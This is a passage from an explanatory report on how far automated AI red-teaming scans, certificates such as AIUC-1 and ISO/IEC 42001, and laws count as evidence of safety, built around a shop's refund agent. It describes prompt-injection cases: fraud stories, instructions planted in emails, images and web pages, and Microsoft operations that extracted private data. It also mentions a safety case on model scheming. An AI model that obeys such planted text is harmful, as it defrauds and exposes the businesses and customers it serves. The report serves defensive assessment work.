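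The House committee asked for evidence of this kind and didn't get it. Clarke asked for hard evidence that the card standard had reduced breaches or fraud. Majka fairly pointed out that nobody knows how many breaches it prevented. Russo later wrote that the evidence had to be indirect, and that fraud rates were at historic lows while card use was rising. But Visa had also introduced real-time fraud monitoring and other protections, so a fall in fraud doesn't show what the standard contributed.

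A fabricated certificate, which reports tests that never took place, is worthless whatever the breach rate among certified companies. The current argument about fabrication is mostly about SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service company's controls that software suppliers often show to customers. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) warns that the market is repeating the mistakes that destroyed Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. It is a press release from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, so it is an opinion rather than a documented case. No breach at a certified AI company seems to be as well documented publicly yet as the three card cases. One proven fabrication wouldn't show how common the practice is, because that would require checking the work behind a random sample of reports.

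### Cyber Essentials and the 92 percent figure

The best-known figures comparing rates for certified and uncertified organizations come from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies organizations for basic protection against common attacks. According to the NCSC, the government's cyber security centre, certified organizations are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The data come from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an October 2024 speech, a UK minister said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improved security.

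A 92 percent reduction means that uncertified organizations file claims 12.5 times as often as certified ones, but certified organizations are an unusual group. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate. That 0.6 percent probably includes a disproportionate number that already installed updates and made backups.

It is possible to estimate roughly how much that could explain. Suppose badly run organizations claim four times as often as well-run ones, and make up 80 percent of the uncertified group but only 20 percent of the certified one. If a well-run organization's claim rate is 1, the averages are

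uncertified: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4

certified: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6

The certified group would then claim 53 percent less often even if the certificate did nothing. These inputs are guesses, and they already assume a big difference between the groups. For this kind of self-selection to produce the whole 92 percent, bad management would have to make claims at least 12.5 times as likely and be at least 12.5 times as common among uncertified firms. A single trait seems unlikely to meet both conditions, so self-selection by careful firms probably explains a good part of the figure but not all of it.

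Other differences between the two groups could explain more of the gap in claims. It isn't clear from the published comparison whether the uncertified organizations were similar in size, work or insurance. An organization that got its insurance free with a certificate may also forget that it is insured, and so make no claim after a successful attack.

An earlier figure partly addresses this problem. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) describes an NCSC finding that certified organizations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The shared policy makes this the better comparison, and the difference is smaller, at five to one. But organizations that bought the policy without getting certified may have done so because they expected trouble, which would raise the uncertified group's claim rate.

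The 80 percent figure also appears in Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the independent study that the government published alongside the speech. Other findings CyberSmart quotes from it are opinions. For example, 80 percent of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. Most of them cannot know what would have happened without certification, though they may well be right.

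The minister also said that organizations that require their suppliers to get certified have fewer incidents involving suppliers. This is somewhat more persuasive, because a supplier that gets certified to keep a customer hasn't selected itself in the same way. But organizations that choose to require certification probably take other precautions with their suppliers too.

Selection doesn't always favour the certified group. TRUSTe's privacy seals attracted less trustworthy websites, and a scheme like that could look harmful even if it did some good. For Cyber Essentials, the insurer could use records it already holds to compare each organization's claims before and after certification. However, some organizations get certified because they have just been attacked, and their claims would probably fall anyway.

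A randomized trial would be better. The government could offer free certification to a random selection of organizations that hadn't applied, then compare claims between all the organizations selected and all those not selected. If 2 percent of organizations normally file a claim each year and certification halves that, the trial would need about 2,300 organizations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if some declined the offer.

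The evidence discussed here includes no equivalent data for AI scans. An insurer that covers losses caused by AI agents could start collecting it by recording which suite each customer ran, which version of the agent was tested, how many messages the agent handles and what it is allowed to do. The shop's refund agent and a chatbot that only gives opening hours might both pass a scan, but any difference in their insurance claims would mostly reflect the fact that only one of them can issue refunds.

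## Which AI rules and certificates accept a scan as evidence

On its own, the shop's clean scan doesn't satisfy any of the AI laws or certificates covered here. Some require much more than a scan, and others don't require adversarial testing at all. A scan comes closest to being enough under a Texas law, but only if it finds a problem.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce large-scale risks. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August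 2026.

The developer's own staff may do the testing. Regulators can ask for the documents that describe it, but the developer doesn't have to publish the results. An overnight scan is adversarial testing in the ordinary sense, but it would be hard to call a list of fixed attacks state of the art when adaptive attackers succeed much more often.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the code, red teaming is one of several evaluation methods. The code calls for developers to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, which a stock scan doesn't do. Independent outside evaluators must normally also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators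 and found none. The developer sends a full report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risks.

These duties fall on the company that made the model, not on the shop. Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers must test these systems before release, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and must make them resistant to attack. Most providers assess their own systems. They have to tell business users what level of robustness and security they tested, but they don't have to publish full results. The EU has moved to postpone most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, so even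 once the rules apply, it may be hard to say how much testing is enough.

A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The shop must tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act doesn't seem to require it to red-team its own agent. A Promptfoo report includes a section on the AI Act by default, and a customer could easily mistake that section for proof of legal compliance.

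### A defence for companies that find their own faults

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It doesn't require testing, but it protects a company from liability if the company discovers its own violation in one of several ways. The law lists testing, including adversarial and red-team testing, as one of these ways. Another is an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with the generative AI profile of NIST's risk management framework or a similar recognised framework.

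The law doesn't say who must run the test or how good it has to be, so an automated scan could be enough. But the scan has to find the violation. A clean report doesn't support this defence, so a company is better off with a strong suite than with a weak one that misses the violation. This is a better incentive than the one in the payment card scheme, where merchants need a pass. A company that found a violation and ignored it would presumably have a harder time in court, although the wording of the defence doesn't mention repairs.

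The defence is of limited use to the shop because most of the law's prohibitions concern deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. An agent tricked into paying a refund breaks the shop's policy but almost certainly not this law. Companies don't have to publish their tests, though the state's attorney general can demand information during an investigation.

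### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. To get certified, a company has to assess risks, assign responsibilities, and document how it checks that its systems work as intended. The company can choose its own methods, so a scan could be part of the evidence, but it isn't required.

An outside body audits the management system and issues the certificate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements to the general rules for certifiers and is meant to make these bodies competent and consistent. The audited company doesn't have to publish any test results.

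Sensiba, an audit firm, says ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. That description is fair, although Sensiba has a commercial interest in giving it because it has provisional accreditation to audit against a rival certificate. If the shop's model supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, that is some evidence that the supplier is managed in an orderly way, but it says very little about how the shop's agent will handle refunds.

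### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a rival certificate, applies to individual AI agents. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements, six of which concern testing by third parties. AIUC attached that release to its comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

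Five of the six requirements oblige the company to appoint outside experts at least every three months. These five cover harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's job, risks that customers have defined, made-up facts, and misuse of tools. The sixth, on resistance to attack, has "third-party testing" in its title, but its text requires only a testing programme, with tests at least quarterly. The shop could use its own scans as part of that programme and as evidence for a further requirement for internal testing before release, but not to meet the five that require outside experts.

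AIUC's *Response to Consultation* gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include the agent's tool restrictions, transaction limits and tool-call records. An independent tester would then try to get the agent to act outside its authority. This evidence is stronger than a scan for a claim about the largest refund an attacker could get, because much of it comes from inspecting ordinary controls rather than attacking the model.

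For the current certificate, accredited auditors assess the controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that the tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios, but that many are versions of the same attack. If each template had 20 variants, as in the shop's scan, 5,000 scenarios would cover 250 different attacks. A certificate lasts 12 months, with tests every quarter. According to Mindgard, AIUC hasn't published what happens to a company that fails a quarterly test.

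AIUC-1 doesn't require companies to publish their results. It calls for internal documentation of major systems, but sharing that documentation with outsiders is optional. The certificate itself reflects only the yearly audit, so a customer should ask for the latest quarterly test, as Zeltser recommends in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

### Who benefits from an AIUC-1 certificate

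Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, objects that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides what to submit. The shop could certify a version of its agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the version that pays refunds. Zeltser also objects that the company picks its own auditor.

A more serious problem is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC's team also helps the client look for gaps before the assessment. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid the agencies.

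AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents fail. This is a reasonable argument that most certifiers can't make. But Mindgard reports that a licensed insurer pays the claims and that AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on losses. If so, AIUC risks only part of its commission when a certified agent causes a large loss. Mindgard also notes that AIUC presents its standard and its insurance as separate products, which doesn't remove the conflict because the same company profits from both. The strength of AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on terms that a customer reading the certificate is unlikely to see.

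AIUC discloses its interest and is fairly frank about certificates' limits. It warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods "can itself become a source of correlated false confidence". It also says that certification shows conformity with specified criteria, and that a provider's certificate doesn't show whether a particular customer has set up the system safely. It recommends reassessing an agent after changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds. On that advice, the shop's certified agent would need reassessing if the shop raised its automatic refund limit from £50 to £500, even if the model hadn't changed.

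### The US accord and its missing standards

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

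The companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the standards arrive, which may not matter much if the auditors spend January getting organised. But nobody yet knows whether an automated scan will count as evidence or what the auditors will have to publish, and the accord doesn't cover the shop.

| Instrument | Testing required | Who may test | Is a scan alone enough? | Test results the company must publish |
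|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Adversarial testing by state-of-the-art methods | The developer or outsiders | Very unlikely | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Usually the provider | No | None in full |
| EU code of practice | Several kinds of evaluation | The developer and, normally, outsiders | No | A summary, if needed |
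| Texas law | None | Anyone | Possibly, if it finds the violation | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented checks of the company's choosing | The company | No | None |
| AIUC-1 | Quarterly tests | AIUC and other outsiders | No | None |
| US accord | Not yet clear | Outside auditors | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

Other guidance is less strict. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asks AI providers for an independent assessment every year, with adversarial testing "where applicable". Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, government agencies "must" test their safety measures by introducing faults, but only "should" do red-team testing.

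### What embedded assessors can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside assessors much more access than any scan has. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access like that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

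In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

A scan sends messages and grades the replies, so it can't show whether the company discarded an earlier scan with worse results. Someone with an employee's access is much more likely to find out. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work "confirmation": the assessor checks how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions, and may repeat some of the tests.

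Embedded assessors still depend on the company they assess. The company chooses them, and OpenAI also has to agree to the scope of their work. Anthropic's comparison to bank examiners is therefore somewhat generous, since a bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit. But embedded assessors have a right to publish, which a tester hired under an ordinary confidentiality agreement lacks. If METR reports a problem that Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet, that will be better evidence of METR's independence than any announcement.

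None of these assessors will look at the shop's agent. A good report on the underlying model could reassure the shop about its supplier, but it wouldn't show whether the agent follows a 30-day returns policy. The shop could give its largest customer similar, more limited access, including every scan it has run and the right to repeat any of them.

### What a filled-in row means

Agent Security Index advises buyers to check that a tool's results map to a framework their auditors know. Suites do this mapping with a lookup table that links each type of attack to one or more entries in a list such as the OWASP Top 10, which describes common risks in applications built on language models. After the scan, the suite groups the results under those entries.

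A filled-in row shows that the suite tried at least one attack of that type. *Red Team Frameworks and Plugins*, a user's table of Promptfoo's tests, lists the evidence for the jailbreak row as "Successful guardrail bypass or refusal", so the row is filled in whether or not the agent resisted.

Promptfoo runs five tests per plugin by default, so a row that depends on one plugin is based on only five prompts. If all five attacks fail, the agent could still give in to 45 percent of such attacks. Even with independent prompts and a perfect grader, an agent with that failure rate would resist all five about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

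A report can also use the same five prompts to mark a risk as covered under other frameworks. According to Cyber Security News, the 2026 edition of the OWASP list maps each of its risks to frameworks from NIST, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance. This saves a security team a lot of work, but a report that lists the risk as covered under four frameworks contains no more evidence than one that lists it once.

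A clean scan is especially weak evidence that an organization follows NIST's risk management framework. One item calls for evaluating and documenting the security of the AI system. The shop's first scan, with about 44 successful attacks, would support that item just as well as the clean one, because both are documented evaluations. Other parts cover who is responsible for the system and what the organization does about the risks it finds, which a scan can't test.

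The labels can also be wrong. The user's table lists the tenth OWASP risk as "Model Bias", but the tenth risk in OWASP's 2025 list was "unbounded consumption", which includes running up a company's computing bill. A reader who relied on the table might think the shop had tested for runaway computing costs when it had tested for bias.

*Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, the web page for a free test suite, advertises "100%" coverage of the standard's security section and lists four requirements. The July 2026 release of the standard has ten in that section, though the page may describe an earlier release. One of the four is the requirement with third-party testing in its title. The suite may contain suitable attacks, but when a company runs them itself, the testing is not third-party.

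A more useful entry would include the route of the attack and the number of attempts. For the shop, it might read "refund claims typed by customers: 300 attempts from 15 templates, none confirmed; instructions planted in emails: not tested". This is longer than a tick, but the customer could see from it that they should ask about the emails next.

### What guidance has fixed since 2024

Feffer and colleagues asked in 2024 whether AI red teaming was security theatre, and found no agreement on what an exercise should cover or what its organisers should disclose. That was fair at the time, but newer guidance has addressed much of the problem with coverage.

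The Japan AI Safety Institute published its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* in September 2024. OWASP released its first red-teaming guide in January 2025, covering the whole application as well as the model. Its October 2026 manual goes further, setting out a process from planning to repair.

NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft in July. Under the draft, testers report the attack success rate, pass@k (how often at least one of k attempts succeeds), and the recall and false-positive rate that readers need to judge the grader. Each confirmed attack becomes a test for later versions and a rule for the people monitoring the system. A scan report that followed the draft would let readers see many of the problems with headline success rates.

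OWASP also published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* in February 2026 to help buyers tell proper testing from "jailbreak-only" offers. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists warning signs, which include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and scores that nobody can reproduce. A vendor also fails if it tests only what an agent writes and not what the agent does with its tools. Under the criteria, a person should verify every severe finding.

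By these criteria, an unattended scan with default settings is a weak test. But the German security firm usd argues in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) that the guide still gives automated tools too much prominence. It also objects to the guide's division between simple and advanced systems, since an apparently simple chatbot may handle private data or trigger payments, and says the guide neglects the websites, databases and permissions around the model. usd sells penetration tests by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in making these criticisms. The last one still matters for the shop, because its order database could leak without the agent being involved.

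Testers with better tools would still need to choose what to test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team hired to test a bank. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors, but they may make employees suspicious and spoil an attempt to talk past them. If the tools don't match what the bank most needs to protect, the team's report can give the bank a false sense of security.

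Disclosure has improved less. The OWASP documents are voluntary, and a company can cite the manual after following only the easy parts. Feffer and colleagues' criticism of what red-teaming organisers disclose still applies to most reports a customer is likely to receive.

### When the tester also sells the model or the filter

OpenAI owns Promptfoo, and many of Promptfoo's users test agents built on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has an interest in the results. It could in principle weaken the attacks against its own models, or put less effort into attacks that work on them. None of the evidence covered here suggests that it has done either.

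The main reply is that Promptfoo's code is open, under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and republish it. This protects well against crude bias. If a release removed an attack that worked well on OpenAI's models, a rival could point to the change and restore the attack. Open code helps less with the attacks that Promptfoo creates on a remote service by default, because users can read the resulting prompts but can't see how the service generated them. It also can't reveal an attack that nobody has added.

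To test for bias fairly cheaply, the shop can save the prompts from a Promptfoo scan and run them, along with a second suite's attacks, against two copies of the agent, one using an OpenAI model and the other a competitor's. If the OpenAI copy looks much safer under Promptfoo but not under the other suite, the shop has reason to investigate. Something other than bias could still explain the difference, since suites vary a lot in which attacks they use most.

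Companies that sell both a test and a protective filter have a different conflict of interest. Agent Security Index lists Gray Swan, Adversa AI and Enkrypt AI as offering both. An alarming scan helps such a company sell its filter, and a clean scan afterwards helps it keep the customer. It may not need to cheat to get either result. Its engineers know which attacks are in the scan, so the filter may learn to block those specific attacks, much as the shop's engineers taught the agent to refuse 15 stories.

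Buying the scanner and the filter from one company has advantages. The company's researchers can quickly turn a new attack into a new defence, and the customer has only one supplier to deal with. NVIDIA's garak works with the company's own filtering software, and Brokman and colleagues noted that this lets users compare a model with and without the filter. The comparison is useful, but the customer should repeat it with attacks that the filter's maker didn't choose.

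### A minimum standard for suites

Most of these laws and certificates cover the system under test or the company that runs it. Brokman and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators also set minimum standards for the red-teaming suites. Under their proposal, a suite wouldn't qualify for detecting a set of vulnerabilities if its grader isn't accurate enough on them, even if it has plenty of attacks. They also proposed a shared platform where developers would submit their suites for comparison on tests that change over time. None of the laws and certificates described here sets a minimum accuracy for graders.

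The idea is good, but accuracy alone is the wrong measure. Suppose 15 of the shop's 300 attacks work. A grader that marks every attack as resisted is 95 percent accurate but misses all 15 successes. A standard should set separate thresholds for missed successes and false alarms, and apply both to each type of attack.

The number of labelled replies matters as well. A grader that catches 18 of 20 successful attacks has a measured detection rate of 90 percent, but by Wilson's formula the true rate could be from about 70 to 97 percent. If it catches 90 of 100, the range is about 83 to 94 percent. A vendor with a mediocre grader could therefore keep testing it on small samples until one result met a 90 percent threshold by chance. Regulators could prevent this by applying the threshold to the bottom of the range and choosing the labelled replies themselves.

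A standard for graders would not cover faults that the suite's attacks never trigger, so a minimum standard would probably also need a planted-fault test like the payment card council's. Until someone runs such a test, a buyer can ask the vendor for the grader's two error rates and the number of labelled replies used to calculate them, and make the purchase conditional on a trial with planted faults.

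## Using a scan in an argument for safety

Even when a scan has a good grader and is backed by a planted-fault test, somebody at the shop still has to explain why its results make it reasonable to let the agent pay refunds. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write such an explanation as an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a stated claim. When the claim is that a system is acceptably safe, they call the argument a safety case.

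*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the classic definition of a safety case: a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given application. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in which large claims branch into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, and SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines a notation for these diagrams.

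Most scan reports present evidence and imply a claim but leave out the argument connecting the two. For example, concluding that an agent can safely handle refunds because none of 300 attack emails succeeded assumes that fraudsters will send emails much like those 300. Writing that assumption down makes it easy to see that it's probably false.

### Building the shop's case

The safety argument starts with the harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* advises red teams to begin with what could go wrong in the real world and work backwards to the attacks. For the shop, the harm is paying refunds that its policy forbids. The attacker is the persistent customer described earlier, with a good language model and 200 emails to send. The system is version 14 of the agent, with its instructions, tools and filters.

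The shop next decides what to claim. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means. The board mostly wants to know how much the shop could lose, but answering that requires a worst-case claim, which the scan can't establish. So the shop makes three narrower claims and writes down what would defeat each one.

| Claim about version 14 | Evidence | What would defeat it |
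|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay more than £1,000 in automatic refunds in any 24 hours | The payment service's code and direct tests of it | A way round the limit, such as two requests that arrive at once |
| The nine fraud stories that worked before the repairs no longer work | Repeated attempts with each story, checked against the refund log | A change to the model since the test |
| Few new fraud stories work | 15 templates that the engineers hadn't seen | Several of the 15 working |

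Five of those 15 templates did work, so the shop has to drop the claim about new stories. It can make the claim again after more repairs, but only with a fresh set of hidden templates.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of an argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outsiders looked for defeaters in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning work secretly against its developers. Two reviewers each examined every element of one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters. If a leading laboratory's case had such gaps, a shop's two-page version probably will too, and asking a colleague to spend an afternoon looking for them takes little effort.

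*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind argument, treats an open defeater as a sign that the case needs more evidence or reasoning at that point, not necessarily as a reason to reject it. One defeater it lists is that two claims rest on the same evaluation method and so don't support each other independently. The shop would have this problem if it used one grader for both the suite's templates and the hidden ones. The paper also notes that many defeaters would defeat an argument based only on what the model can't do, but matter less when the case relies on controls outside the model. That is a good reason for the shop to put the payment limit at the top of its case and the scan lower down.

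Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier can update the model outside the system owner's control. This may be the hardest defeater to rule out. The shop can ask for a fixed model version, or treat any unexplained change in its regular scans as a reason to reopen the case.

### Where a suite earns its place

Suites are most useful for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken. Microsoft released a free tool for this, RAMPART, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* explains that engineers write each attack as an ordinary software test, and that a failed test can stop a release as any other bug would. RAMPART is built on PyRIT, which security researchers use on finished systems, but Microsoft intends RAMPART for engineers who are still building one. RAMPART also runs harmless scenarios, which the shop needs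 because an agent that refuses every refund would pass all the fraud tests.

RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a rule such as "safe in at least 80 percent of runs". The rule has to suit the harm. Suppose the shop runs a fraud story ten times and allows two failures. If a new version raises the fraud's success rate from 10 to 30 percent, it still has a 38 percent chance of passing. Such a rule might be acceptable for testing an agent's tone of voice, but not for testing refunds.

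For refunds, the shop could allow no failures and send each of the nine old stories 29 times, for a total of 261 emails per release. This gives a 95 percent chance of catching a story that works one time in ten, provided the shop checks the stand-in refund tool's log. The chance falls to 88 percent if the shop relies on its grader instead.

Another strength of suites is their breadth. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports a test of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The final stage of their training had been only in English, yet their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team couldn't say whether this would hold for languages with less training data, but a suite makes this easy to check. In another operation, a model usually refused an illegal request in text but often complied when the same request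 was written on an image. The shop's customers send photographs of broken kettles, so its scan should include some photographs with instructions written on them.

Scans also save money on human testers. If a tester charges £1,000 a day and spends the first two days rediscovering the shop's nine stories, the shop has paid £2,000 for faults that a scan could have found overnight.

There is less evidence that routine scanning makes systems safer. In CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, says RAMPART cut the work of reproducing a reported flaw, finding its variants, fixing them and testing again from about a week to hours. This saving is useful, but the figure comes from the company that makes the tool, and it measures speed rather than safety. No source discussed here reports a measured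 fall in failures due to routine scanning, or documents a regression that a scan caught before release. Companies could easily collect this evidence by recording every release that a scan stopped and whether an engineer then confirmed the fault.

### What Microsoft adds to its scans

Microsoft has its own suite and still employs people to attack its products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* draws on more than 80 operations up to October 2024. In one, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to find an application's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In another, the team found that a video application used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. The outdated copy could have let an attacker reach internal systems.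 A suite that sends prompts and grades replies would probably have missed both weaknesses.

By 2025 Microsoft's red team was doing more than 100 operations a year, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialised in severe risks such as biological weapons. But the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, so most presumably got routine tests without a red-team operation. Microsoft's researchers also found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in model graders.

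People also find kinds of failure that no catalogue lists yet. In June, Microsoft (2026) added seven failure modes to its list for AI agents, after a year of operations had confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others. One is an attack through the plug-ins, prompt templates and tools that an agent gets from other companies. In July, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced funding for 18 university laboratories and called outside expertise essential "in many cases", partly because no internal team knows every language and region.

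These are a company's accounts of its own work, and they mostly give counts of activities rather than of failures prevented. Still, Microsoft keeps paying for experts even though it has more reason than most to believe in automated testing. The shop can't afford a red team, but it can probably hire a tester for a few days.

### Limiting what a successful attack can cost

Better testing won't justify a claim about how the shop's agent behaves in the worst case. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* advises designers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. For the shop, that means assuming a fraudster will sometimes talk the agent into requesting a refund, and making sure the request can't do much damage.

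OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses almost the same example. A human support worker who can give refunds and gift cards has rules to follow. The employer still expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so other systems limit how much any customer can receive. OpenAI recommends asking which controls would apply to a person in the agent's job and building those. Microsoft (2025) similarly combines defences that work most of the time with fixed blocks and requests for the user's consent.

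The shop's payment service already rejects any refund larger than the order price. Suppose the shop also limits automatic refunds to £50 each and sends larger ones to a member of staff. At £50 each, 400 successful emails about 400 orders would still cost the shop £20,000. So the shop also limits automatic refunds to a total of £1,000 in any 24 hours. The agent can then pay at most 20 refunds of £50 in that time, even if it accepts every claim it receives.

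The total also depends on how quickly somebody notices. If staff read the refund log at nine every weekday morning, the longest gap is the 72 hours from Friday to Monday. A fraud that starts just after Friday's check can therefore cost at most

3 × £1,000 = £3,000

The limit has to apply to any 24-hour period, not each calendar day, or a fraudster could take £1,000 just before midnight and another £1,000 just after. Honest refunds count towards the limit too. Once the agent reaches it, further claims wait for a person, so an attacker who uses up the limit could still delay honest customers' refunds.

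Approval by a person is a weaker limit than code because people can be fooled. The approver should see the order date, the delivery record and any exception code from the shop's own database, not just the agent's summary, because whoever misled the agent has also influenced what it writes. If the payment service also caps approved refunds at £1,500 in any 24 hours, the shop can lose at most £2,500 through both routes in that time, and it would lose the full amount only if both the agent and an employee were fooled.

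It also matters who can give approval. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, asks the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception is reasonable when the agent acts on the user's behalf, but the shop's users are customers, who mustn't be able to approve a refund in advance.

Limits like these make the tester's results more useful. AISI has published an example safety case that bases the decision to release a system partly on an estimate of how much effort an attacker needs to get past its safeguards. If the shop's tester needed 120 emails to win one £50 refund, few people would make the effort. The £1,000 limit still matters, though, because the next person can copy the wording that worked and needs only one email.

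To test the limits, an engineer can send the payment service a request for £50.01, two simultaneous refunds for one order, and a twenty-first refund of £50. The engineer should also list everything else the agent can give away. If it can issue gift cards or send replacement kettles, a cap on refunds won't cover them. A cap also doesn't protect customers' addresses, so the order database should return only orders that belong to the logged-in account, whatever the agent requests.

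### A permission boundary under adaptive attack

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, tested a more general design for limiting what an agent can do. Every input gets a trust level based on how it arrived. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. A small program outside the model uses only these levels, not the content of the text, to decide which task to run and whether to allow an action. A web page that says "the operator has approved this" therefore still gets the trust level of a web page.

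Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which untrusted text could change the task or authorise an action, then used a mathematical argument to extend the result to longer chains of inputs. In a separate test, an attacking model got ten tries at each scenario, and none of its 12 attempts to trigger an action succeeded. The defences that protect the text of the answer were weaker, resisting 87 percent of adaptive attacks compared with 94 percent of fixed ones. The attacks that succeeded made changes such as switching the language of an answer or turning it into a haiku.

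The 12 failed attempts alone are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 22 percent. The proof is much stronger, but it assumes that the outside program works correctly and that every input is labeled correctly. The study also has a single author and used one mid-sized model, with 30 scenarios for each type of attack.

The design would solve only part of the shop's problem. It would stop the hidden line in a courier's notice from triggering a refund, because the notice ranks below the customer's own request. But the shop wants customers to be able to ask for refunds, and the program doesn't check whether what they say is true. The shop would still need the cap to limit refunds to customers who lie about a manager's approval.

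### Watching the live agent

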